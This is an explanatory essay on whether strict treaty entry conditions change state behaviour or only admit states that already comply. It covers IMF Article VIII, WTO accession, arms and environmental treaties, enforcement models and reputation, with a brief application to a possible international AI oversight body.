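# Screening versus constraining: do strict entry conditions change states or only admit those that already comply?

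## What it means for an entry condition to screen or to constrain

In international relations, screening and constraining are two explanations for why states that belong to a treaty or an international organisation mostly keep its rules, and often keep them better than states outside. On the constraining explanation, the terms of entry, or membership itself, made those states act differently from how they would have acted outside. On the screening explanation, the terms led states that were already willing to comply to join and the rest to stay out. The political scientist von Stein (2005) compared the two explanations in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using thirty years of data on members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

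Screening and constraining explain a good compliance record equally well, but they have different effects when entry conditions become stricter. Stricter conditions that constrain can change states' conduct more, while stricter conditions that only screen produce a smaller membership that would have behaved the same way anyway.

### Entry conditions and accession

An entry condition is something a state must do or promise before it can join a treaty or organisation. Accession is the process of joining one that other states have founded. Treaty lawyers use the word more narrowly. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* defines accession as the act by which a state that never signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, the step by which a signatory binds itself, and is possible only if the treaty allows it or all the parties later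 agree to it.

Entry conditions differ in kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Under its statute, members of the United Nations or of a UN specialised agency became initial members by signing within ninety days and ratifying. A later applicant needs the approval of the existing members, who must first judge it "able and willing" to carry out the obligations of membership. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that wants to join it has to act, by bringing its economic and trade policies into line with WTO rules and negotiating with the members how much access it will guarantee to its own markets. In 2023 the WTO had 164 members, and 25 countries were negotiating to join.

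A condition can also be informal. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a government promises not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. Any IMF member may accept that obligation at any time, but von Stein writes that the Fund's Executive Board has been fairly successful in getting governments to wait to accept it until they have lifted most or all of their restrictions.

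### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that conduct matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused the conduct. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, calls a rule effective to the degree that it leads to observable, desired changes in behaviour. Some analysts judge effectiveness by whether a treaty solved the problem that prompted it, but Raustiala prefers the narrower definition because so many other things affect whether a problem gets better.

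His examples show how much the two can differ. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so the quotas changed almost nothing. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. In the 1990s, former Soviet states met many of their environmental commitments because their economies had collapsed and their factories were discharging less waste. States are especially likely to comply without effort when a treaty has little depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define as the amount of change it demands, compared with how its members would have acted if the treaty had never existed.

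Speed limits show the reverse. Most drivers exceed them, yet they appear to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonableness", the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. Raustiala also reports that most of the very fast drivers came from other states, and the missing limit may have drawn them there. The rule change may therefore have altered who was on the road as well as how fast people drove, and the same difficulty arises with treaties.

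To settle such questions, researchers would need to know the treaty effect, which is the difference between what a member does and what the same state would have done had it not joined. They can look up what Brazil did as a member of some treaty, but they can't observe what it would have done outside that treaty in the same year.

### Why a comparison with outsiders misleads

Comparing members with non-members, the obvious substitute, risks selection bias, the error of crediting a treaty with differences that existed because of who chose to join.

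Von Stein explains the error with a medical comparison. Suppose doctors test a new drug by letting sick and healthy people choose whether to take it. Most of the sick will take it in the hope of a cure, and most of the healthy will decline because of the side effects. If the doctors then compare the health of those who took the drug with that of those who didn't, they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the drug and how much from the disease. A drug that worked quite well could look harmful. Medical researchers avoid this problem by taking only sick patients and randomly assigning them to the drug or a placebo, so that the groups start out alike, but nobody can randomly assign states to treaties.

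In the drug trial, the people in the worst condition sign up, so the comparison makes the treatment look worse than it is. With treaties, the usual worry is that the states in the best condition sign up, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. Researchers overstate a treaty's effect when whatever makes a state more likely to join also makes it more likely to behave well, and understate it when the same cause makes the state more likely to behave badly. The simple comparison is sound if whatever leads states to join doesn't affect their later conduct.

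Researchers can measure some of these causes, such as a country's growth rate, its foreign reserves, or whether it is borrowing from the IMF, and compare members with outsiders in a similar position. Other causes do not appear in published statistics. The standard example is "political will", which may lead a government both to enter an agreement and to stick to it. For Article VIII, von Stein suggests a government's commitment to sound economic policy and its wish to be in good standing with the Fund. A government with plenty of both will sign and will also leave payments free. Because the data include the signature and the free payments but not the motives, an ordinary analysis attributes the effect of the motives to the signature. Controlling for the measurable causes can only partly correct this bias, and von Stein cites work showing that in some cases it makes the bias worse. The main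 statistical remedies are matching, which pairs each joiner with a non-joiner that looked similar beforehand, and selection models, which estimate the choice to join and the later conduct together.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 eligible states join a treaty. Of the 40 members, 38 (95%) comply with its rule. Of the 60 outsiders, 18 (30%) also comply, although the rule doesn't bind them. A supporter might well cite the gap of 65 percentage points as the treaty's achievement.

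Now add one fact about existing practice, meaning what states were already doing before the terms were on offer. Of the 40 members, 34 (85%) already behaved as the rule requires before they joined. Suppose that those 34 would have gone on doing so outside the treaty, and that the other six would have gone on not doing so. The gap then splits into two parts:

observed gap = (members' compliance − what members would have done outside) + (what members would have done outside − outsiders' compliance)

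65 = (95 − 85) + (85 − 30) = 10 + 55

The treaty effect is 10 points, or four states out of 40. The remaining 55 points are selection.

These results depend on the supposition because the 85% figure describes the members' past conduct, while the formula requires their conduct in a world where they never joined. Some of the 34 may have started complying in order to get in. If ten did, and would not have complied otherwise, only 24 of the 40 members, or 60%, would have complied outside the treaty. The treaty effect then rises to 35 points and selection falls to 30. Each state that started complying only to gain entry shifts 2.5 points from selection to the treaty effect. The table shows other ways the supposition can fail.

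| What the 40 members would have done outside the treaty | Would have complied outside | Selection | Treaty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 34 early compliers carry on; the other six do not comply | 34 (85%) | 55 points | 10 points |
| As in the top row, but two of the six come round for reasons of their own | 36 (90%) | 60 points | 5 points |
| As in the top row, but four of the 34 lapse | 30 (75%) | 45 points | 20 points |
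| As in the top row, but ten of the 34 had changed only to get in | 24 (60%) | 30 points | 35 points |
| As in the top row, but 22 of the 34 had changed only to get in | 12 (30%) | 0 points | 65 points |

All five rows fit the same observed facts. 38 of 40 members and 18 of 60 outsiders complied, and 34 of the members already complied before entry. If more than 22 of those 34 had reformed in order to join, selection would be negative. As with the patients who chose the drug, the joiners would have done worse than the outsiders without the treaty, and the 65-point gap would understate the treaty's effect.

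The treaty effect in the table also applies only to the 40 states that joined. The example does not show how much the 42 non-complying states outside the treaty would change if they joined. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to von Stein, insist that researchers decide in advance whether they want to estimate the effect on states that joined or on states that did not, since the two can differ.

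### Three moments at which terms can act

A treaty's terms can affect states when they decide whether to apply, while they prepare for entry, and after they join.

At the application stage, entry conditions work by deterring states. A government that dislikes the conditions, or expects the members to reject it, does not apply. This is pure screening, and it can produce an excellent compliance record without changing any state's behavior.

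Between application and entry, governments may change their laws and policies because they want to get in. This is called anticipatory compliance, and the WTO asks for it by design. It is also the hardest part of the process to identify from outside, because a state that reforms in order to join leaves much the same evidence as one that reforms for its own reasons and joins afterwards. Von Stein found that conduct began to shift about four years before governments accepted Article VIII, and thought selection was the more likely explanation. Simmons and Hopkins answer that any such changes a treaty induces are part of its effect, and that leaving them out makes the treaty look weaker than it is. In the worked example, this disagreement accounts for the difference between an effect of 10 points and one of 35. Applicants still waiting for admission also count as outsiders. If some of the 18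 compliant outsiders had reformed in the hope of admission, the treaty would have changed their conduct too, but the comparison would count that change as compliance among non-members rather than as an effect of the treaty.

After entry, the prospect of admission can no longer motivate a state, so whatever keeps it compliant has to come from membership itself. A government may have joined intending to comply and then run into a recession or other unforeseen trouble. Simmons and Hopkins expect such a member to try harder than an outsider would, because it has staked its reputation on keeping its promise. Membership then constrains by preventing a lapse, as in the row of the table where four states would otherwise have lapsed. Some states may also come to see their interests differently through long dealings with other members, which scholars call socialization, while others may relax their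 compliance once admitted.

The same terms can work at all three moments. A condition that takes real political effort to meet will keep out unwilling governments, and may also bind willing ones more tightly than they would have bound themselves. Simmons and Hopkins point out that evidence that a treaty screens is not evidence that it doesn't also constrain. The dispute is then about how much of a given record screening and constraining each explain.

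Governments may soon face this question for artificial intelligence. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant common baselines for the most capable AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). No known AI agency yet inspects its members and sets demanding terms for entry. If states founded one and its members complied well, that could be because the agency had changed how companies build powerful models. It could also be because the agency had admitted states that have no such models, along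 with a few whose companies already ran the required tests, while a frontier state (one whose companies or agencies train the most capable models) stayed out because of the terms.

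## The case that treaties mostly admit states that already comply

Downs and colleagues made the best-known argument that a good compliance record reveals little about a treaty's power. They were answering what they call the managerial school, a group of political scientists and lawyers who hold that states mostly keep their treaties without threats, and that help works better than punishment when they don't. Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but they deny that cooperation can therefore go much further without enforcement. They argue that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway, so a state gains little by breaking them and small threats are enough to deter it.

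### The orchestra and the easy pieces

To explain the error, they imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, and she does not consider how hard the music was.

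States seldom spend years negotiating terms that they expect to break, so existing treaties are an unrepresentative sample of those that states could have written. Like the patients in the drug trial described earlier, states choose whether to take part, but they also adjust the terms to suit themselves, whereas the patients' treatment was fixed. Either way, the members are already close to the required conduct before the treaty has any effect.

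Depth corresponds to musical difficulty. Ideally, Downs and colleagues would measure how much of the benefit available from perfect cooperation a treaty captures. Since nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve, they use the definition given earlier and suggest two rough ways to estimate what states would have done without the treaty. One assumes that conduct at the time of signing would have continued, and the other extends the trend of the preceding years. These methods can give very different results. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, its emissions are already falling by three units a year, and a treaty sets a limit of 85 units in five years' time. The treaty requires a cut of 15 units by the first method, but no change from what the country would have done anyway by the second.

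### Why deeper terms need heavier punishment

The article's theory centers on a model of two trading states, each of which sets a tariff in every period. Each state likes to protect its own producers and suffers from the other's tariff. This is a prisoners' dilemma. Each state prefers to keep its own tariff high whatever the other does, yet both would rather have two low tariffs than two high ones. In Downs and colleagues' example, both tariffs start at 100%, and a treaty would cut them by the same percentage.

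A small tariff cut is easy to sustain. At 100%, each state's tariff is already its best reply to the other's, so a state loses almost nothing by lowering it slightly and gains almost nothing by cheating. A larger cut moves each state further from the tariff it prefers, and the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The article's appendix approximates each state's interests near the starting point with a quadratic formula. Under that formula, doubling the cut quadruples what a state gains by cheating for one period, while the benefit of the treaty, for small cuts, only about doubles.

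Fear of what follows must therefore hold the treaty together. If one state cheats, the other responds by returning to high tariffs for some number of periods, and both lose the benefit of the treaty while that lasts. A state has no reason to cheat as long as

extra gain from cheating once ≤ treaty benefit per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

Here n is the number of periods of punishment, and 0.95 is the discount factor, which means that a benefit one period from now is worth 95% of the same benefit today. This corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. With two periods of punishment, the sum in brackets is about 1.85, so the treaty holds if a state gains no more from cheating than 1.85 times what the treaty brings it in a single period. With endless punishment, the longest possible threat, the sum reaches 19.

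In the example, a 5% cut in tariffs needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Longer threats support larger cuts, but each extra period adds less, and even endless punishment supports a cut of at most 37.19%. Beyond that, a state would gain by cheating whatever punishment the other threatened, even where both would be better off keeping a deeper treaty. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example and don't measure the limits of any real trade agreement. In general, deeper treaties need heavier punishment. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did. The punishment can come from an international tribunal, one injured state acting alone, or a refusal to cooperate on some other subject.

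Governments may therefore refuse terms that demand more than the available punishment can enforce, negotiate them down to what they would do anyway, or join and break them. Only the last worsens the compliance record. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010) adds that governments are often unsure how burdensome a promise will be to carry out, so they enter agreements cautiously and often write terms that preserve the status quo.

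The argument applies only where a member could gain by breaking the treaty. When states agree on rules for bank transfers or for emergencies at sea, nobody gains by breaking them, so enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument loses its force if most important treaties are of this kind. They also concede that nobody can observe states' payoffs directly, so they turn to the historical record.

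### Arms, trade and pollution

If enforcement were irrelevant, many states should have sharply changed course under treaties that lacked it. Downs and colleagues find few such cases among the arms agreements that the United States has made since 1945. The treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed kept weapons out of places where neither superpower had cost-effective plans to put major systems. When the two governments limited missile defences in 1972, neither had the technology or the budget to deploy a large system. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

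Three later agreements fit the theory less well. The INF treaty eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, the CFE treaty sharply reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%. None provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that they have "no easy answer" to these cases, but they question whether the agreements were as deep as they look when compared with the conduct of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. That reply fits START, signed in July 1991, better than the INF treaty, signed in December 1987. It also shows how easily a defender of the theory can accommodate a difficult case by changing the counterfactual.

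Several agreements with ambitious terms and weak enforcement had poor compliance records. Japan systematically broke the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, often in secret, and two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Governments in eleven international fisheries commissions saw little reason to make their fishermen obey rules that others would ignore. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, allowed the losing party to veto a ruling, and its members authorised sanctions only once. Violations were common, including European subsidies for oilseeds, American sugar quotas and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus fruit. When governments agreed to much deeper liberalisation in the negotiations that created the WTO, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

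Oil tankers provide the clearest before-and-after comparison. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school stresses that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Tanker owners had strong reasons to avoid installing the tanks but did so anyway, so this is a case of constraint.

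These cases were hand-picked. Downs (1998) reports a more systematic test in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, using fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. He and his colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74.

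That association is strong, but it doesn't show whether penalties make deep promises possible or whether governments already determined to change accept penalties they never expect to face. Downs also measured depth by how far conduct had moved since signing, so his scores include changes that would have happened anyway. He points out that the rarity of punishment doesn't show that it is unimportant, as the managerial school believes. Punishment could be rare because treaties need no threats, or because the threats work and never have to be carried out.

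A much broader review supports the same conclusion. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, as did treaties with enforcement mechanisms, but most others did not. A policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggests that enforcement could make treaties in other fields more effective too. That may be right, but governments choose which treaties to enforce. If someone had insisted on penalties in a treaty that governments were unwilling to enforce, it might have lost members or never been created.

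### Whether anyone can measure depth

The most serious difficulty is that a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, illustrates the problem. Downs and colleagues treat it as shallow because most of the cuts came before ratification. They rely partly on work by the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were ready to make voluntarily.

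Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that much of the emissions data behind that conclusion was estimated, and that the data overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the UN Environment Programme. When he repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the relationship between national income and emission cuts on which the conclusion rested no longer held. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their data were the right ones to use because policymakers at the time were responding to them. This is a reasonable defence of a model of governments' decisions, but it does not show how far emissions actually fell. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded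 that the protocol did have a real effect. Countries may also have made some of the early cuts in anticipation of the protocol's requirements.

So a leading example of a shallow environmental treaty remains in dispute. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of depth are crude, but they see no reason why the errors should distort the relationship they want to study, between depth and enforcement. Their critics face the same difficulty, because they too must estimate what states would have done without the treaty. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* describes a method that compares actual performance with both this no-treaty estimate and the best collective outcome. In one version of the method, researchers rely on the judgment of a specialist in the case when they have no better source.

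Sometimes, though, the terms themselves show whether a state already complied. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, cites the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which measured cuts against 1990 emissions. Russia's economic collapse had already reduced its emissions greatly by the time it ratified. Meyer also describes negotiations over acid rain in which the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology. It had already installed much of that technology, and a percentage cut from current emissions would have cost it more.

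### Whether shallow treaties deepen

A second objection is that a treaty's first terms are a poor guide to its eventual effect. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) describes a common strategy of starting with light obligations and raising them as the members gain experience. The ozone agreements followed this path. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required members to do little more than cooperate in research and exchange information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

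Downs doubts that membership drove this change. American chemical producers had quickly developed substitutes for CFCs, which gave them a reason to lobby for restrictions. He also compared fourteen environmental agreements that began with broad membership, soft obligations and no coercive enforcement with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The median agreement in the second group was 53% deeper on his scale, and nearly a third of the first group appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after he allowed for the number of members. Because he studied only 21 agreements and used a rough scale, this is weak evidence about any particular treaty, but it suggests that agreements don't deepen automatically.

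A treaty's depth can also grow while its text stays the same. As missile-defence technology improved, the 1972 limits began to forbid systems that the United States might otherwise have built. Downs and colleagues expected this to strain the treaty unless enforcement grew as well, and thought it had already begun to do so. A term that requires no change at entry may therefore constrain a member years later, if the member doesn't break it or leave.

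### The strong claim and the weak one

Downs and colleagues write that high compliance is "often" the result of undemanding treaties, not that treaty terms never change conduct. Their own accounts of the tanker rules and the WTO describe terms that did change conduct once penalties backed them. They also make the stronger claim that most treaties are shallow, which is plausible but rests on prominent cases and on estimates of depth that other researchers can dispute.

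The weak claim, that compliance rates cannot show whether a treaty's terms changed anything, is much harder to dispute than the strong one, as the worked example in the previous section showed. Doubts about measuring depth weaken only the strong claim. Meyer adds that compliance rates can also understate a treaty's effect. A government may join knowing that it will fall short, because it wants outside pressure to push its successors towards a policy. The state's conduct may then improve a good deal while it still counts as a violator.

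Screening can also help a treaty to constrain. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime might admit only states that will seldom have reason to break its rules. The regime loses what the excluded states would have contributed, but the remaining members can set deeper terms and enforce them. This may be why many deep regimes are small and large ones tend to be shallow, though Downs and colleagues leave open whether states have to choose between depth and size. Downs later proposed starting with a small group of this kind and admitting other states in sequence.

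The tariff model covers promises that states keep or break once a treaty is running, when the only sanction is how the other members respond. It leaves out the members' power to refuse entry to a government that has not met their conditions. A government that badly wants to join may therefore make deeper changes than any later punishment could have forced on it. Whether those changes last after entry depends on how much the government would lose by undoing them.

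## The case that entry terms bind governments before and after they join

A government that breaks a treaty usually loses something, and Simmons and Hopkins use that loss to explain both screening and constraining. On their account, joining places two burdens on a government. Before ratification, it must assemble a coalition that includes people who want to bind it as well as people who merely like the policy. After ratification, it loses something whenever its conduct falls short of its promise. A government that plans to break the treaty would take on both burdens for nothing, so most governments that join intend to comply and think they can.

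One would expect a treaty that constrains governments to screen them too. If breaking promises had no consequences, insincere governments could sign as readily as sincere ones. But screening doesn't prove that a treaty constrains, since an organisation can also screen applicants and then ignore them once they join.

Simmons and Hopkins also expect the later consequences of breaking its promise to keep a member compliant when unforeseen trouble tempts it to stray. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, models a state's decision to comply by weighing what it would give up against the value of the reputation it would protect.

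Suppose ten states belong to a treaty, and each would lose trust worth 5 units by breaking it. In a given year, six have nothing to gain by breaking it, while the other four would gain 1, 3, 6 and 12 units. The states that would gain 1 or 3 units comply only because of the treaty, and those that would gain 6 or 12 break it, though all ten may have joined in good faith. Eight of the ten comply, compared with six that would have done so outside the treaty, so the treaty effect is 20 percentage points.

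### How breaking a commitment becomes costly

Investors and traders can punish a government that breaks its commitments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that the IMF's Article VIII works this way. Investors and traders doubt that a government will keep payments free of restrictions when times are hard. A government that accepts Article VIII commits to a written standard that the IMF's Executive Board interprets. It also consults regularly with the Fund's staff, and the Fund publishes data that outsiders can use to check whether the government is complying. A breach is then easier to recognise, and businesses that dislike it can go to a competing country. A government that foresees this has a reason to keep payments unrestricted.

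Official punishment plays little part in this chain. The Fund can bar a violator from borrowing, but it has rarely done so, and members who might vote for a penalty know they could be next. Market pressure also has limits. Simmons expects investors to tolerate restrictions when many similar countries impose them, because investors learn little about any one government from a general lapse and punishing them all is expensive. A government that regularly ignores property rights also has little reputation to lose.

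Pressure to comply can also come from inside the country. In a later book on human rights treaties, Simmons argued that it has to, because other governments seldom care enough about how a state treats its own citizens to enforce such treaties. In her account, ratification puts a subject on the national agenda at a time the government did not fully choose. Litigants can then cite the treaty in court, and campaigners can attract supporters by demanding that the government keep its promise. Swaine (2012), in *Ersatz Treaties*, sets out this argument and questions it.

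Swaine asks why a constitution or statute with the same wording would not work as well as a treaty, since judges know domestic law better and treaties in many countries face legal obstacles before a court will enforce them. He also thinks a treaty can shift the agenda only within a narrow range, because it adds little if it matches existing plans and fails if it conflicts with them. These objections apply less to entry conditions than to treaties in general. If a government passes a law to gain admission, courts may later rely on that law alone, but the entry condition still caused the law.

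Other members can also withhold benefits. They can refuse to admit a state, or suspend its benefits after it joins. The threat of suspension is credible only if they can deny the benefit to one state without hurting themselves, as a trade body can with market access. Brewster (2009) points out in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that excluding violators from climate agreements or the nuclear non-proliferation treaty would undermine the goals the members joined to pursue.

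Finally, a government may join in order to bind its successors. The next government inherits the commitment and can reverse the policy only by breaking the commitment or withdrawing from it. Article VIII binds successors unusually strongly because a state cannot formally rescind its acceptance.

This kind of lock-in is imperfect. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that a shift in the party orientation of a country's executive, to the left or the right, affected whether the country kept its commitments to open its capital markets. Brewster explains why a new government may not be deterred by the damage to its country's reputation. Governments rarely look as far ahead as the theory assumes states do, and they care less about the state's reputation as they near the end of their time in office. Foreign observers also follow elections, and if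 they already expect a new government to behave differently, they learn little from its breach.

Most treaties also allow withdrawal. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, counted 572 unilateral withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications. Exit may be rare because it has serious consequences or because few members want to leave, and the second explanation is again a matter of selection. More recently, The Nation (2026) criticised the United States for withdrawing from a series of international bodies, including an Asian anti-piracy agreement. Voters at home may not punish withdrawal much. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, describes an announcement of withdrawal as mainly a cue to the leader's own supporters, who are the most likely to follow it.

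### Reform before entry

If membership is valuable and breaking its terms is damaging, governments have two reasons to change before they join. Existing members may demand it, and Simmons and Hopkins add that changing early lets a government find out whether it can comply before it risks its reputation by committing. A comparison that starts at the date of entry leaves out this anticipatory compliance.

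Suppose ten states restrict payments in year 1. In year 2 an organisation announces that it will admit only states without such restrictions. Eight of the ten lift their restrictions by year 5, join in year 6, and don't reimpose them. A researcher who compares year 5 with year 7 will find no change in the eight and conclude that they already complied when they were admitted. If the researcher starts from year 1 instead, the comparison will show eight reforms, but not how many of them the entry terms caused.

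Matching does not solve this problem. Simmons and Hopkins paired states that accepted Article VIII with states that did not but had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years. This is a sensible guard against selection, but it treats any reform that a government completed in order to sign as part of the starting point, so their estimate covers only what happened from the year of signing onwards. The same problem is larger for WTO applicants.

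Von Stein grants that governments might have lifted payment restrictions before signing to build a good reputation, but gives four reasons for doubting it. The Fund usually raised the legal commitment only after pressing governments to lift restrictions, which would be odd if the commitment motivated them. Signatories restricted payments more often in later years than in the year they signed, although governments that had reformed for the sake of their reputation should have wanted to keep it. States that eventually signed restricted payments less than states that never did, even more than four years before signing. And she found little sign that the commitment constrained states once she accounted for selection.

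These reasons vary in strength. The long-standing gap between future signatories and other states is good evidence of selection, but states that differed from the start could also have reformed in order to sign. The finding that signing did little to constrain governments afterward rests on a disputed estimate, and even if it is correct, a condition could change conduct before entry and have no effect afterward. The relapse fits that pattern. Von Stein attributes the exceptionally good conduct in the year of signing to the Fund's informal condition that governments lift their restrictions first. The condition either led some governments to lift them or determined when they signed. The relapse is therefore better evidence against lasting constraint than against the claim that governments reformed in order to sign.

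To separate the two readings, researchers would need evidence on which they make different predictions.

| Evidence | If states reformed in order to join | If they would have reformed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| When reform begins | After members announce the terms, with further reform when members tighten them | On a national timetable, such as after a change of government |
| What changes | Mainly the practices that the terms name | Related policies as well |
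| What happens when a dispute unrelated to the applicant's conduct blocks its entry | Reform slows or reverses | Reform continues |
| Conduct after admission | Slips, unless membership has a hold of its own | Continues as long as the government's aims do |

Simmons and Hopkins apply a version of the test in the second row. A government that really wants to liberalise should show it in other decisions, so they check whether it had opened its economy to foreign capital or joined the GATT. A blocked application would be stronger evidence. If an existing member vetoes an applicant over a border dispute, the applicant's chance of joining falls, but its view of the reform may stay the same. Such cases are probably rare, and a long delay can also change a government's aims. Evidence on conduct after admission is the weakest of the four, because a lasting reform is consistent with either reading.

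### Whether one breach spoils a whole reputation

The main theoretical objection concerns reputation with other states. In the usual account, states comply because they fear that a breach would make other governments think them unreliable and offer them less in future negotiations. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, accept each step of this account but think a breach damages a state's reputation much less widely than it assumes. They argue that if every breach harmed every relationship, states would comply more than they do, and a given state would not keep some treaties so much better than others.

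Their explanation starts from the fact that complying is harder at some times than at others. A recession may make a tariff promise painful to keep without affecting a human rights promise. When a state breaks a treaty, its other partners have reason to revise their opinion of it only for agreements that are affected by the same kinds of shock and that the state values no more than the treaty it broke.

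Downs and Jones compare this with hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, his employer may decide he is untrustworthy and drop the plan to let him look after the house over the winter. If the employer has known him for years and he has always done his work, the employer concludes only that he can't program.

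States draw similar distinctions. The United States was known for being behind on its dues at the United Nations but for paying them at NATO. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker lamented the damage to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that this worried anyone in Germany, because the United States clearly valued its commitment to Germany far more than its commitment to Haiti.

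Reputation should therefore support compliance most in trade and security, where shocks spread widely, and least in environmental and human rights treaties. Where members can direct an agreement's benefits at particular partners, reputation also protects powerful partners better than weak ones. New states and new regimes are an exception, because others have no separate records to consult and must judge them on whatever they do first. This matters for accession because some applicants are new states or have new regimes.

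Punishing a state in one field for its conduct in another doesn't necessarily show that the state has a single reputation across fields. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO because of China's human rights record. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty, in which a state cuts cooperation where it will hurt the offender most. A state worried about reliability would instead cut cooperation where it had most to lose from another breach. Linkage can still constrain governments, but only if another state is willing to apply the pressure, and Downs and Jones think such cases are rare. They conclude that "reputation matters, just not so much as some might like."

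Guzman replies that divided reputations bind more tightly in some fields. If only trade conduct affects a country's reputation in trade, each breach there does more harm because a good record elsewhere cannot offset it. A country that hopes for many more trade agreements therefore has a strong reason to comply. The same country may care little about its reputation on the environment, and there the division weakens its reason to comply. He adds that reputation, like any other influence, works at the margin, so we should expect uneven compliance. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses reputation altogether, but Downs and Jones do not, and it does not restore the claim that reputation supports treaties in general. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that the usual accounting is too narrow in another way, because violations can also lead other states to see the violator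 as a security threat.

Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to withdraw from a treaty, comparing how often fellow members and non-members ratified treaties with that state before and after it left. Fellow members ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with it afterwards, while the rate for non-members did not change significantly. The decline extended to treaties on other subjects only when the state had left a security or economic treaty.

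The pattern across subjects is close to what Downs and Jones predict. The lack of reaction among non-members fits less well, because a non-member with a similar agreement should also have taken note. Schmidt explains this by arguing that withdrawal sours relations with the partners it affects directly. The other members were angry when France left NATO's status of forces agreement in 1966, even though they had known of its intentions. A loss of 7–8% matters, but it is probably too small to stop a government that badly wants to leave. Withdrawal is also public and usually lawful, so a concealed or disputed breach may have quite different consequences.

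### When the terms should have no effect

Brewster's most serious objection is that reputation can explain any outcome. The United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of WTO rules. Guzman's theory would fit the claim that this damaged the country's standing in every field, but also the claim that it did so only in trade in politically sensitive goods. The constraining view is testable only if its supporters specify in advance where it predicts nothing.

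The reputational theory predicts nothing where states have no temptation to break a treaty. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Both will comply perfectly, but neither will improve its reputation by doing so. A very strong temptation, however, outweighs what a state would lose by a breach, as it did for the state that stood to gain 12 units in the example above.

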